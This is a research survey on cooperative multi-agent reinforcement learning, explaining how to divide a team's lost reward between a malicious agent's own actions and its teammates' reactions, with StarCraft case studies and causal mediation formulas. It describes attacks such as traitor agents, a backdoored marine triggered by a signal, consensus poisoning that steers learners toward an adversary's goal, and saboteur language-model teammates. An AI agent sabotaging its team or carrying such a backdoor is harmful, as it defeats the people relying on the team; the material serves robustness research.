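# Dividing a team's lost reward between a malicious agent and its teammates' reactions

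## Why a fall in team reward does not show who caused it

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several AI agents learn by trial and error to do one task together. They all receive the same score, the team reward, which rates the whole group. Researchers have trained such teams to run traffic lights, balance power grids, steer groups of robots and fight battles in video games. If one agent turns malicious, the team reward usually falls, but the score doesn't separate two causes of the fall. The malicious agent stops doing its share of the work or obstructs the task, and its teammates, which still aim for a high reward, change their behavior in response.

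An agent's observation is the part of the world it receives as input at a given moment. *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gross, Betten and Spieker, 2026) defines an agent's policy as the rule that turns observations into actions. This rule is usually a neural network, which stays the same once training ends. An episode is one complete run of the task, and most studies report the reward the team collects over an episode.

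The adversary is the one member that acts to lower the team reward. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) formalize this situation in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* ("Byzantine" is the computer-science term for a part that may fail in any way, including the worst). An attacker takes over one agent at the start of an episode and keeps it until the end. The teammates do not know which agent it is and have only their own partial observations, and their policies stay fixed after training. Besides hostile takeover, *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) lists malfunction and silent compromise through prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in the text that a language model reads. An agent may have to treat an adversary differently from a partner who is merely bad at the job, as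 Fujimoto, Chatterjee and Ganguly (2022) point out in *Ad Hoc Teamwork in the Presence of Adversaries*, but this is hard to do if the two look alike.

### A fixed rule can produce different actions

Many of the measurements come from StarCraft II, a real-time strategy game. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced a set of small battles in which a separate agent controls each soldier and the game's scripted AI controls the enemy. The reward counts damage and kills, and adds a bonus for winning. An episode ends when one army is dead or when time runs out, which counts as a defeat. Each agent sees only what lies within a fixed radius, including the position, health and latest actions of teammates there. It cannot tell whether a teammate it doesn't see is dead or just too far away.

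An adversary that walks off and hides changes what its teammates see, which can change what they do. Suppose training has left a soldier with this rule, invented here and far simpler than a real network: if a comrade in sight is shooting at an enemy, shoot the same enemy; if no comrade is in sight, back off. The soldier shoots alongside a loyal comrade but backs off when the comrade leaves, because its input has changed while its rule has not. The comrade's absence can also affect the soldier indirectly, when an enemy that the comrade would have killed survives and the soldier turns to deal with it. So even if a paper reports that the teammates' policies stayed fixed, the teammates may not have behaved as usual.

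Two ideas from the study of causation, interventions and counterfactuals, help to state the problem. An intervention sets one variable by overriding its usual causes and leaves every other mechanism alone. In the gas grill example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), pouring in kerosene and lighting it with a match sets the flame regardless of the knob's position. A counterfactual is a claim about what would have happened if something had gone differently. If the flame was high and the meat came out well done, one counterfactual is "had the flame been low, the meat would have been rare."

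### Two StarCraft teams that lost

Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020), in *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, attacked a team of two Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and three Zealots, which fight at close range. The enemy had the same five units. The researchers corrupted one Stalker's observations so that it chose harmful actions, while the other four agents kept their trained policies. Average team reward fell from 20 to 9.4, and the win rate fell from 98.9% to 0%.

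The study has a comparison that might help show how much of that loss the Stalker itself caused. In separate runs of 500 games each, the researchers chose the Stalker's actions directly. When it acted at random, the team scored 11.10 and won 3.4% of its games. When it followed a policy trained to do as much harm as possible, the team scored 9.35 and won none. Roughly 8.9 of the 10.65 points lost under the harmful policy were therefore also lost when no malice was involved.

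We can't attribute those 8.9 points to the missing fighter alone and the remainder to sabotage, because a Stalker wandering at random also changes what the other four see. The winning bonus distorts the figures as well. A team that loses narrowly gets none of it, so a small loss of fighting strength can greatly reduce the reward. In the replays, the attacked Stalker left its team at once and hid until the others were almost beaten. Lin and colleagues sometimes saw it lure teammates along, but they did not measure how much reward the team lost as a result. They wrote that being able to isolate the impact of malicious agents is "crucial" for robustness.

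Two years later, in *Towards Comprehensive Testing on the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2022) gave an adversary full control of one agent, which they called the "traitor". They tested teams trained with two common methods, QMIX and MAPPO, in the same five-unit battle and in another with eleven marines on each side. Each figure below is an average over 32 games, and the figure without the traitor comes first.

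| Battle and training method | Win rate | Team reward | Enemies killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five units, QMIX | 96.88% → 0% | 19.74 → 10.07 | 4.94 → 1.34 |
| Five units, MAPPO | 100% → 0% | 20.00 → 11.59 | 5.00 → 2.13 |
| Eleven marines, QMIX | 100% → 6.25% | 20.00 → 9.88 | 11.00 → 4.81 |
| Eleven marines, MAPPO | 100% → 0% | 20.00 → 10.53 | 11.00 → 6.31 |

The traitor hid behind its team while the others fought and lost. Once they were dead, it walked forward and the enemy killed it too. Guo and colleagues write that the others "attack as normal", but in the next sentence they write that the traitor's action "affects the decision of its teammates" and so leads to their defeat. If the others really fought as normal, the team lost because it was one fighter short. But if the traitor changed their decisions, the team lost at least partly because they fought differently.

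### The win rate fits both explanations

Suppose the ten loyal marines of the eleven choose exactly the targets they would have chosen with a loyal eleventh. With one gun fewer, each enemy takes a little longer to die and does more damage in the meantime. This disadvantage compounds, and the ten lose. Now suppose instead that the ten could have won with a dummy in the eleventh place, but the traitor's position behind them draws some of them out of line. They stop concentrating their fire on one enemy at a time, a basic technique of the game, and they lose. Either case can produce a win rate of 0%. The count of dead enemies does not distinguish them either, because a missing gun and scattered fire both leave more enemies standing.

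The fall in reward is one known number, but the adversary's part and the teammates' part are both unknown. A fall of 10 points could be 10 from the adversary's own conduct and none from the teammates' changed actions, or 2 and 8, or even 13 and minus 3 if the teammates adapted well and won back three points. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2023), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, describe the effects of agents' actions as "interleaved rather than isolated", because what one action does to the outcome depends on how the others respond to it. The same difficulty arises without an adversary. Gross and colleagues flag an episode as a failure when its reward falls below a threshold, and they note that this does not distinguish agents making incompatible choices from a single agent playing badly. *MAGIC* (2026), which proposes a training method for cooperative teams, is motivated by a similar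 problem, that the shared reward rates the joint behaviour and does not directly indicate whether one agent's action will help its teammates coordinate.

A small fall in reward is just as hard to interpret. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back (2026)* describes teams of language models that ranked items by their usefulness for survival, with one member instructed to sabotage the result. The teams' performance barely dropped. The paper's hypothesis is that group discussion dilutes any opinion far from the rest, including a saboteur's. If so, the saboteur's contribution may have been quite harmful by itself, and the others' reaction cancelled most of the harm. But the drop would have been just as small if the saboteur had little power over the result.

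In the StarCraft case, a team of ten marines could have won, but this does not show that the traitor changed what its ten teammates did. Guo and colleagues remark that ten trained marines normally beat eleven computer-controlled ones almost every time, which is some evidence that the traitor's team lost because of how it fought. But those ten trained as a team of ten, while the traitor's teammates trained with an eleventh marine who did its job. The teammates may have repeated their usual moves without any change, and moves that suit eleven may be wrong for ten.

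Li and colleagues come closer to observing a harmful reaction directly. Their battle sets four marines against three, so the fight is even if one of the four is an adversary. In teams trained with two older methods, an adversary drew two loyal marines out of the battle just by moving down the map, and the last one faced three enemies alone. Here the teammates did fight differently, and it is hard to believe that this didn't lower their reward. Teams that the researchers had trained to judge who might be an adversary stayed in the fight and scored close to the maximum. But nobody ran the older teams with an idle fourth marine, and they might have lost some of those games that way too.

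In all these cases, we still do not know whether the team would have lost if the adversary had acted exactly as it did but its teammates had acted as they would have with a loyal teammate. Answering this counterfactual question requires intervening on the teammates' actions. Running more games without this intervention would make the estimated win rate more precise but would not answer the question.

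### Why the answer matters

The two causes call for different repairs. If the team lost because work went undone, it needs spare capacity, such as an extra marine or enough slack for the others to cover the gap. If it lost because the others reacted badly, the designer should retrain them with faulty or hostile partners. An extra marine does little for a team that follows the adversary out of the battle, since the extra marine may follow it too, and retraining cannot make four agents enough for a task that needs five.

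Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Coach-assisted Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Framework for Unexpected Crashed Agents*, tried both repairs, but with broken agents rather than malicious ones. In their StarCraft battles, each agent had a set chance, the crash rate, of acting at random for a whole episode. On an evenly matched map with eight units a side, raising the crash rate from 1% to 10% cut the ordinary team's win rate from 85.3% to 43.6%. On a map with the same enemies but a stronger team of eight, it fell from 88.6% to 68.6%. The maps also differ in units and tactics, but the team's spare strength seems to have roughly halved the drop in win rate.

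The results for retraining are more mixed. On a map with eight marines against five Zealots, the same rise in the crash rate lowered the ordinary team's win rate by 22.5 percentage points and that of a team trained with crashes by 13.1. On another map, with three Stalkers against five Zealots, the retrained team won 79.2% of games at the higher crash rate, and the ordinary team won 56.9%. Most of that gap must come from better play in general rather than better reactions to crashes, because the retrained team was already ahead by almost as much at a crash rate of 1%, where only about three games in a hundred contain a crash.

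In a toy task from the same study, the loss comes almost entirely from missing work. Two agents have 20 steps to touch two buttons on a grid, and each agent sees only its own location. When one agent freezes, the other cannot notice, so it heads for its own button as it would with a working partner. Then it wanders, and the second button stays untouched. The frozen agent did nothing to mislead it. Yet retraining solved the problem, and an agent that had trained with crashes went on to touch both buttons. The team already had spare capacity in its unused steps, but the working agent had never learned to use it. Matching the repair to the cause is therefore a rule of thumb, and a designer may need both kinds of repair.

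Large evaluations still report only the team's total reward. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports 82,620 experiments and defines robustness as the expected total reward under a disturbance. It found that a team that withstands noise in every agent's actions may still fail when noise affects a single agent's observations. This measure shows that the team fails, but not how much of the failure results from the other agents' reactions.

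Dividing the loss takes several steps, and their order matters. An investigator first lists the ways teammates can change their behaviour, because the effect of any reaction left off the list is likely to be blamed on the adversary. The investigator then defines exactly what counts as the adversary's loss and what counts as the reaction. It is only then worth rerunning the task with the teammates' actions held fixed, and measuring each agent's contribution by removing or replacing it. Those methods mostly give averages, so explaining a particular defeat means tracing one action's effect through one episode. Teams of language models need their own version, which separates the adversary's wrong vote from the votes it gains by persuasion. Sometimes the task can't be rerun, and the investigator has to identify the responsible agent from a log alone. What the division can establish depends on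 which of these steps were possible.

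## List the ways teammates change their behaviour

Teammates can react to an adversary in four main ways. The adversary's moves may put them in situations their training did not cover, or may break a habit the team depends on, such as shooting at one enemy together. Teammates that are still learning may adopt the adversary's goal. Teammates may also take over the work the adversary should be doing, which makes the loss smaller. Several of these reactions can occur in a single defeat, and their effects can partly cancel each other out.

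### Unfamiliar observations

A trained network usually chooses sensible actions when its input resembles its training input, but its output can be almost anything when the input is very different. Agents mostly train with competent partners, so a soldier's network may never have been trained with a partner that abandons its post.

*Weaponizing Actions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, McCalmon and colleagues, 2022) tested several adversaries in three small tasks. In the landmark task, three agents had to cover three landmarks. In the deception task, two agents knew which of two landmarks was the target and had to hide it from an opponent. The third task was a StarCraft battle between two teams of three marines. When the adversary misbehaved at every step, the most damaging policy cut the team reward by about 33% in the landmark task, at least 85% in the deception task and at least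 84% in StarCraft, where one variant reached 89.6%.

These are total losses, and the replays suggest that the part caused by teammates' reactions varied a lot. In one replay of the landmark task, the adversary moved off just before a teammate reached a landmark. The teammate then stood between two empty landmarks until the episode ended, although covering either one would have been better. In the deception task, the adversary left the decoy landmark, which could reveal the target, and its teammate carried on as before. That task had one of the largest falls in reward in the study, but the teammate's reaction may have caused hardly any of it. Liu and colleagues count the lack of a reaction as a weakness too, since a good teammate would stop relying on a partner that isn't doing its job.

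They attribute the losses to the adversary pushing its teammates' networks "off distribution", meaning away from the inputs seen in training. But they recorded rewards, positions and win rates, not how unusual the inputs had become. The explanation fits the teammate stranded between two landmarks, but is less convincing for the whole range from 33% to 89.6%.

### Broken conventions

Some choices work only if everyone else makes a matching choice. *Position* (2026), which argues that teams need to coordinate after training as well as during it, gives an example with as many lanes as agents and room for one agent in each lane. A lane with a single agent adds 1 to the team reward, and a lane with several agents subtracts a penalty *c* for each of them. Ten agents can earn the maximum of 10 in any arrangement with one agent per lane, so they need a convention about who goes where. If one agent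 then moves into an occupied lane, the reward drops to 8 − 2*c*, because one lane is now empty and two agents share another.

In StarCraft, the usual convention is to attack the weakest enemy together. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, disrupted such conventions without a malicious agent by adding small errors chosen to make the agents' observations inconsistent with each other. If each agent sees a different enemy as the weakest, they can all follow the same rule and still shoot at different targets.

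Andam and colleagues also used a food-gathering game, which gives a rough idea of how much the disagreement slows a team. In the strict version, agents could collect food only if all of them acted on it at the same moment. The ordinary version did not require this. With medium-sized errors, episodes became 12% to 52% longer in the ordinary version and 23% to 139% longer in the strict one. The increase was larger in the strict version on all four grids where both were available. Some of that difference must come from individual mistakes, though, because a single lost agent holds up the whole team in the strict version.

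A malicious agent can scatter its teammates' fire just by moving. In *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yan and Liu (2024) trained one of eight marines to fight normally until a particular signal appeared, then work against its team for 20 steps. In a normal game, the marines killed enemies one at a time and four of them survived. In an attacked game, the team opened the same way, but then the malicious marine walked away from the battle while staying in view. Two teammates moved to worse positions or stopped shooting, the remaining shots spread over several enemies, and the whole team died. This is only one pair of games, but the teammates' actions changed when the attack began.

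### Teammates that keep learning

In all these cases, the teammates' policies stayed fixed. An adversary can do more lasting damage if its teammates are still learning from it. Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta (2021) proved in *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* that, under one learning method, a single adversary can make the whole network maximise the adversary's objective.

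The setting differs from StarCraft in that each agent has a private reward. The honest agents want to maximise the average of everyone's rewards, but they can't see the others' rewards directly. So each agent keeps an estimate of the average reward and an estimate of how much future reward the current state is worth. At every step, it does two things:

1. It corrects both estimates using its own reward.
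2. It replaces them with a weighted average of its own estimates and those of its neighbours.

The averaging spreads information about rewards through the network. Like the other agents, the adversary sends its estimates to its neighbours, but it skips the averaging, so it influences the others without being influenced by them.

A simplified example shows why this works so well. Suppose that four honest agents start with an estimate of 0, the adversary always reports 10, and each honest agent takes a plain average of all five values each round. The honest estimates rise to 2, then to 3.6, and reach about 9.9 after 20 rounds. In the full method, the honest agents also correct their estimates toward their own rewards. But these corrections shrink as training goes on, while the averaging stays at full strength, so in the end only the adversary's reward determines the estimates. Every agent improves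 its policy according to those estimates, so the joint policy settles at a local maximum of the adversary's objective.

The proof assumes that there is exactly one adversary, that every agent observes the full state, and that the communication links connect the network on average. It also assumes that the estimates are linear functions of the same features and that the policies change more slowly than the estimates.

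Figura and colleagues then tested five agents on a six-by-six grid, using neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover. Each agent had its own target cell and lost reward for being far from it and for colliding with others. All five reached their cells after 200 training episodes when there was no adversary, but when one of them was an adversary, only it reached its cell. The adversary's reward hardly depended on the other four, except that they could collide with it, so they had little reason to sabotage each other. They more likely failed because they no longer had a reason to go to their own cells.

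This kind of reaction can outlast the adversary, because its teammates keep the policies they learned from it even if someone removes it after training. Language models can also adopt a teammate's wrong answer without any training, when the teammate persuades them in a single conversation.

### Covering for the adversary

Teammates' reactions can also reduce the loss. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, de Souza Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler (2026) trained simulated drones, in teams of one to eight, to collect data from sensors on the ground. In the tests, drones could crash permanently, and the survivors had to visit the sensors that the lost drones had not reached. A policy trained without crashes completed 99.60% of missions when no drone could crash and 99.66% at the highest crash rate in the main test, where the average mission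 still took about 31 seconds.

In a harder test, the researchers started with five drones and raised the chance of a crash at each step to as high as 100%, though the last remaining drone could not crash. The policy kept a high success rate throughout. Another policy, which had always trained with exactly five drones, failed far more often as crashes became more likely. Both teams had the same number of drones and faced the same crash rates, so most of the gap probably comes from how the surviving drones behaved.

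A team succeeds in this study if it finishes within 500 seconds. In a separate test without crashes, a lone drone took 118.8 seconds on average and a team of five took 46.0, so a team could lose a lot of time to crashes and still count as fully successful.

The survivors also had unusually good information. A crashed drone disappeared from their input at once, and they always knew which sensors still needed a visit. A malicious drone would presumably stay on the map, and its teammates might leave part of the area to it. *Position* describes a more general version of this problem, in which the right new division of work depends on something no agent can observe locally. In the lane example, suppose the adversary leaves its lane and enters a teammate's. That teammate should move to the empty lane, but if a second teammate also moves there, the two collide.

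*Beyond Perfect Teammates* (2026) lists four ways an agent built on a language model can fail to recover from a problem caused by an unreliable teammate. The agent may not notice the problem, may not find the exchange where it happened, may misjudge what went wrong, or may diagnose the problem correctly but fail to fix it.

### Measuring the reaction without using the reward

To find out how strongly teammates react, an investigator can look at their actions and ignore the score. One measure is mutual information, which is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Here it is how much the adversary's action reveals about a teammate's next action. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, split it into two terms:

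mutual information = H(teammate's next action) − H(teammate's next action, given the adversary's action)

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty. It is 0 if the next action is certain and 1 bit if two actions are equally likely. In both terms, the state of the game and the teammates' current actions are known. The first term, which Li and colleagues call minority influence, is the uncertainty about the teammate's next action before the adversary's action is known. The second is the uncertainty that remains once it is known. They call the second term, with its minus sign, majority influence.

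They kept the first term of the mutual information and dropped the second, because an adversary can increase the second without affecting its teammates. The teammates' policies are fixed, so the easiest way for the adversary to raise the mutual information is to conform, adjusting its own actions until they predict what the teammates were going to do anyway.

Neither mutual information nor the first term alone is quite what an investigator needs. In the invented cases below, a teammate can advance or retreat, and would always advance beside a loyal partner.

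| Case | First term | Second term | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adversary leaves half the time, and the teammate retreats exactly when it leaves | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |
| The adversary leaves half the time, and the teammate picks at random either way | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| The adversary always leaves, and the teammate always retreats | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last case, the adversary changes all of the teammate's actions, yet both terms are zero. This is because mutual information compares the adversary's possible actions with each other, and this adversary always takes the same action. In the case with random choices, the first term is as high as it can be, even though the teammate ignores what the adversary does. Measuring the reaction requires comparing the teammate's actions with what it would have done beside a loyal partner.

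Yu and colleagues made this kind of comparison by running the simulator forward one step with the malicious marine's normal action, then returning to the same state and running it again with the malicious action. They counted the teammates whose next action differed. The count covers only one step, so it misses reactions that take longer to develop.

Li and colleagues' final attack also goes beyond the first term. They rewarded the adversary for moving each teammate toward a particular bad action. Because a second learning agent chose these actions by how much they helped the adversary, the measure is no longer independent of the reward.

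Li and colleagues tested the attack on six StarCraft tasks and six tasks with simulated robot bodies, and it beat its rivals in 10 of the 12. They also tested it on ten small wheeled robots that had to gather in one place, running each attack ten times. The adversary scored higher when the robots were farther apart, and its average score was 5.43 higher than under the best rival attack, a statistically significant difference. Under the rival attacks, the adversary drove away and the others gathered as usual, but under the new attack a teammate left the group and joined the adversary. Some of the 5.43 points must come from the teammate's reaction, but the adversary's own position may also have differed.

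Other comparisons tested the parts of the attack on one StarCraft battle and one simulated running robot. Removing either the one-way measure or the choice of target actions weakened the attack on both. With the robot, restoring the majority term made the adversary less harmful than one trained on the reward alone. The researchers also tried ordinary mutual information as a bonus at four weights. It often did worse than no bonus, and the results got worse as the weight increased. Even the finished measure helped only at moderate weights; of the five tested, from 0 to 10, the best was 0.1 in StarCraft and 1 for the robot.

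### A large reaction can cost very little

The reaction loss is the reward a team loses because teammates act differently. The number of changed actions is a very poor guide to its size. Suppose all ten agents in the lane example move one lane to the right, and the agent in the last lane moves to the first. Every agent has changed its action, but the reward is still 10. If just one agent moves into an occupied lane instead, the reward falls to 8 − 2*c*.

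Yu and colleagues' results also suggest this. They trained the malicious marine both to lower the team reward and to change its teammates' next actions, and varied the weight given to each goal. The figures below show how far the win rate fell, as a share of the normal win rate, for teams trained with two common methods.

| What the malicious marine trained to do | Fall with VDN | Fall with QMIX |
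|---|---|---|
| Lower the team reward only | 79.1% | 69.0% |
| Both goals, with equal weight | 91.6% | 90.7% |
| Change teammates' next actions only | 13.2% | 11.2% |

The marine did little harm when its only goal was to change its teammates' actions. Adding that goal to the other one did much more harm, probably because the marine then learned to cause the changes that mattered. But Yu and colleagues don't say how many actions each version changed, so the marine in the bottom row may simply have been bad at influencing its teammates.

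Liu and colleagues tested an adversary with a similar goal. It did more harm than random behaviour in the landmark task but less in the deception task. When it interfered in a quarter of the steps of the landmark task, the average number of covered landmarks fell from 1.61 to 1.01, compared with 1.31 when an adversary acted at random for as many steps. In the deception task, with interference at every step, the agents' average distance from the target rose from 0.163 to 0.427, compared with 0.540 under random behaviour.

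A team can suffer because its members influence each other too little. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, divided teams into two groups and measured how much one group's actions revealed about the other's. They separated the effect on what the other group observes next from the link between the two groups' actions. Their attack minimises both by hiding the groups from each other and choosing actions that weaken the link. It did more damage than conventional attacks in a food-gathering game and in a more random version of the StarCraft battles. Li and colleagues, by contrast, did harm by increasing an adversary's influence on its teammates, so a large loss can accompany either a rise or a fall in influence.

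A large reaction can help, as it does with the drones. When one crashes, the others have to fly to places it would have covered, and a mission can fail if they don't.

### Training for better reactions

Researchers have tried for years to train teams that react well to adversaries. In *Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Value Decomposition*, Phan, Belzner and colleagues (2021) trained teams against a varying number of adversaries, since practice against a fixed number may not prepare a team for any other. They expected larger teams, which have more resources, to compensate better. Their teams did better in the worst case than teams trained with earlier methods.

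More recent training varies the kind of disruption as well. Lee and colleagues trained StarCraft teams under an attack the researchers designed, with new groups in every episode, and compared them with teams trained by eight other methods. Some of the older methods worked well against the attack they had trained on but did much worse against the new one. Most of the older methods also did much worse when the researchers disabled one or two randomly chosen soldiers. With one soldier disabled, Lee and colleagues' teams won 88.4% of games on a map with eight marines and 88.7% on a map where a flying medical unit heals the others.

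The replays show that the new teams had learned to cover for each other. When one marine was in danger, a healthier one moved forward to hold the line. When the attack drove the medical unit away, injured soldiers went to it for healing, then returned to the fight. Lee and colleagues say such behaviour is rare after ordinary training. But the kind of practice matters a lot. When they replaced the hidden observations in training with a standard type of misleading observation, the win rate on the eight-marine map was only 38.5%.

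It is less clear whether teams need to practise with faulty partners. In *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction*, Mguni, Sun and colleagues (2025) improved robustness on four benchmarks by making agents malfunction during training in the states where performance depended on them most. De Souza Lamenza and colleagues found no consistent benefit from crashes in training once the team size varied. These findings are compatible because a crashed drone leaves behind a smaller team, which the survivors have already practised with, while a malfunctioning agent stays and keeps acting.

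Newer training has therefore made some teams much better at covering for a missing or disrupted member, at least in simulation, but it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from better reactions. In the more random StarCraft battles, Lee and colleagues' teams also did better than the others when there was no attack, so part of their advantage may come from playing better in general.

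## Decide what counts as the adversary's loss and what as the reaction

An investigator who wants to measure how much reward a team lost through teammates' reactions to a malicious agent has to decide what to compare those reactions with. Several comparisons are reasonable, and they can give different answers for the same loss. An invented team of couriers shows why.

Four couriers have ten parcels to deliver, and the team earns one point for each parcel that arrives on time. One courier carries three and its teammates carry the other seven. In the reference run, everyone follows the plan and all ten parcels arrive on time.

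Then the courier with three parcels turns malicious. It leaves its parcels at the depot and parks across the front gate, which makes one teammate's parcel late. Two teammates notice that something is wrong and drive back to the depot. They get stuck at the blocked gate, and three more parcels arrive late. The team earns 3 points, so the total loss is 7.

| What the courier with three parcels does | What its teammates do | Team reward |
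|---|---|---|
| Works | Keep to the plan | 10 |
| Stays idle | Keep to the plan | 7 |
| Sabotages | Keep to the plan | 6 |
| Sabotages | Drive back to the depot | 3 |
| Works | Drive back to the depot | 8 |

The teammates choose their own actions only in the runs that earn 10 and 3. In the others, the investigator decides what they do. The run that earns 8 looks odd because the teammates drive back to a depot where nothing is wrong. The gate is open, so they get through quickly and only two parcels are late.

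### Two ways to pin the teammates

Pinning means forcing agents to repeat the actions they took in another run. If the investigator pins the teammates to the reference run while the adversary sabotages, the team earns 6, so the direct loss is 10 − 6 = 4. The remaining 6 − 3 = 3 is the reaction loss, which occurs because the teammates leave the plan.

Comparing the saboteur with an idle courier splits the direct loss further. When the teammates keep to the plan, the team loses 3 points from the missing work if the courier is idle, and 1 more from active obstruction if the courier is a saboteur. The teammates have to be kept on the plan in the idle run too. Otherwise, they might drive back to look for the idle courier, and the loss would include their reaction to idleness. The StarCraft comparison with a randomly acting Stalker had this problem.

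The investigator could also keep the teammates' behavior the same as in the attacked run, so that they drive back to the depot whatever the other courier does. The team then earns 8 with a working courier and 3 with the saboteur. By this comparison, the adversary accounts for 8 − 3 = 5 of the lost reward and the teammates' reaction for only 10 − 8 = 2.

Both calculations are correct, but they differ on one parcel, which is late only if the gate is blocked and the teammates also drive back. This loss is an interaction, meaning it needs both causes. Pinning to the reference run counts it as part of the reaction, and pinning to the attacked run counts it against the adversary.

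| Method | Adversary's part | Reaction's part | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pin to the reference run | 4 | 3 | counted in the reaction |
| Pin to the attacked run | 5 | 2 | counted against the adversary |
| Average the two | 4.5 | 2.5 | split equally |
| Report it separately | 4 | 2 | 1 |

Averaging treats the two causes alike. With only two causes, the averages are their Shapley values, which are more often used to divide credit among several agents. But an average is harder to interpret, because no change to the adversary or its teammates would recover exactly 4.5 points.

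### The formulas behind the two answers

Medical researchers faced this problem long before anyone trained teams of agents. A drug may act on a disease directly and may also change something else that affects the disease. Robins and Greenland (1992) studied how to separate the two effects in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, and Pearl (2001) gave general formulas in *Direct and Indirect Effects*.

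In the courier example, let *a* be 1 if the courier sabotages and 0 if it works. *M*(*a*) is what the teammates would do in response, so *M*(0) is keeping to the plan and *M*(1) is driving back. *Y*(*a*, *m*) is the team reward when the courier does *a* and the teammates do *m*. E denotes an average over episodes.

natural direct effect = E[*Y*(1, *M*(0))] − E[*Y*(0, *M*(0))] = 6 − 10 = −4

natural indirect effect = E[*Y*(0, *M*(1))] − E[*Y*(0, *M*(0))] = 8 − 10 = −2

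total effect = E[*Y*(1, *M*(1))] − E[*Y*(0, *M*(0))] = 3 − 10 = −7

These are changes in reward, so a loss is negative. The term *Y*(1, *M*(0)) describes a run in which the courier sabotages but its teammates act as they would have if it had done its job. Such a run could not happen without pinning.

The direct and indirect effects add up to −6, but the total effect is −7. Pearl proved that the total effect always equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. The reverse change here starts from the attacked run, keeps the sabotage and puts the teammates back on the plan. That raises the reward from 3 to 6, an effect of +3, and −4 − 3 = −7. In a linear system, reversing a change only flips the sign of its effect, so the direct and indirect effects would add up to the total. The couriers' system is not linear, because driving back lowers the reward more when the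 gate is blocked.

Papers name these effects differently, so a "direct effect" in one paper may be a different amount from a "direct effect" in another. *Graphical models for mediation analysis* (2018) explains that Robins and Greenland called the −4 a "pure" direct effect and the remaining −3 a "total" indirect effect, and that Pearl later introduced the word "natural". For the other pairing, in the terms of *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators*, the −5 is the total natural direct effect and the −2 is the pure natural indirect effect.

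*Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* gives a formula for the interaction that uses the same four rewards:

interaction = *Y*(1, *M*(1)) − *Y*(0, *M*(1)) − *Y*(1, *M*(0)) + *Y*(0, *M*(0)) = 3 − 8 − 6 + 10 = −1

One point out of seven is a small disagreement, but an interaction can be as large as the whole effect. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates proteins in the body and then attacks a disease together with them. Neither the drug nor the activated proteins have any effect alone. An investigator who holds the proteins at their untreated level finds no direct effect of the drug and attributes the whole effect to the proteins, while one who holds them at their treated level attributes it all to the drug.

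The same could happen in a team if an adversary prepares an ambush and a teammate's detour leads into it, but neither the ambush nor the detour does any harm without the other. An investigator who holds the teammates to what they did in the reference run would then attribute the entire loss to the reaction.

### Choose the comparison by the question

Each way of pinning answers a practical question. In Pearl's example, a firm deciding whether to hide a decision from a competitor needs to know the decision's effect "unmediated by the competitor's reaction", which is a natural direct effect. For the couriers, the natural direct effect is the loss of 4 that the saboteur would still cause if its teammates kept to the plan. The reaction loss of 3 is what a designer could recover by training the teammates to keep to the plan with the saboteur still in the team.

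Pearl's firm might also bluff by making the competitor believe it has made a decision that it hasn't. The bluff's result is a natural indirect effect. For the courier team, the equivalent is a false alarm, where the teammates drive back although their colleague is working and the team loses 2 points. The remaining 5 points are what the team would gain if a working courier replaced the saboteur but the teammates still drove back.

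The reference run is usually the better choice for pinning, because an investigator mostly wants to know what the teammates' reaction did while the adversary was there. In this report, "direct loss" and "reaction loss" always mean the losses under that choice. The reward for the false alarm is still worth measuring, because with all four rewards a reader can see how large the interaction is and work out the other split.

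An investigator could instead hold the teammates to actions that they took in neither run. Pearl calls the result a controlled direct effect. Suppose all the teammates stay parked at the depot. The team earns 3 points if the other courier works and none if it sabotages, so the loss is 3. This loss includes no obstruction, because the courier has no teammates on the road to obstruct. A controlled direct effect is useful when a designer plans to make teammates follow a fixed procedure, but it doesn't explain a loss that occurred when they did something else.

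Robins and Greenland showed that an experimenter who randomises only the exposure cannot separate direct and indirect effects without special assumptions, even if the same people go through both conditions. For a team, the exposure is the adversary, so ordinary runs give the rewards 10 and 3 but never the 6 or the 8. A simulator can produce those two as well, because it lets the experimenter also set the teammates' actions.

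### When the teammates cover for the saboteur

Now suppose the teammates respond well. They go in by a side gate, collect the three abandoned parcels and share them out. Only one parcel is late, so the team earns 9. If they made the same moves when the courier was working normally, they would find no parcels to collect, and the wasted trip would make one of their own parcels late, so the team would again earn 9.

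Pinning to the reference run still gives a direct loss of 4, because the saboteur acts exactly as before. The reaction loss is 6 − 9 = −3, because the teammates recovered three points by reacting, so the total loss is 1.

These amounts make little sense as percentages of the total loss, because the adversary would be responsible for 400% of it and its teammates for −300%. If the teammates had fully made up for the sabotage, the total would be zero and the percentages would be undefined. When the total is small, an ordinary measurement error can also greatly distort the percentages. Points are safer, and they show that the sabotage was just as harmful as in the bad defeat.

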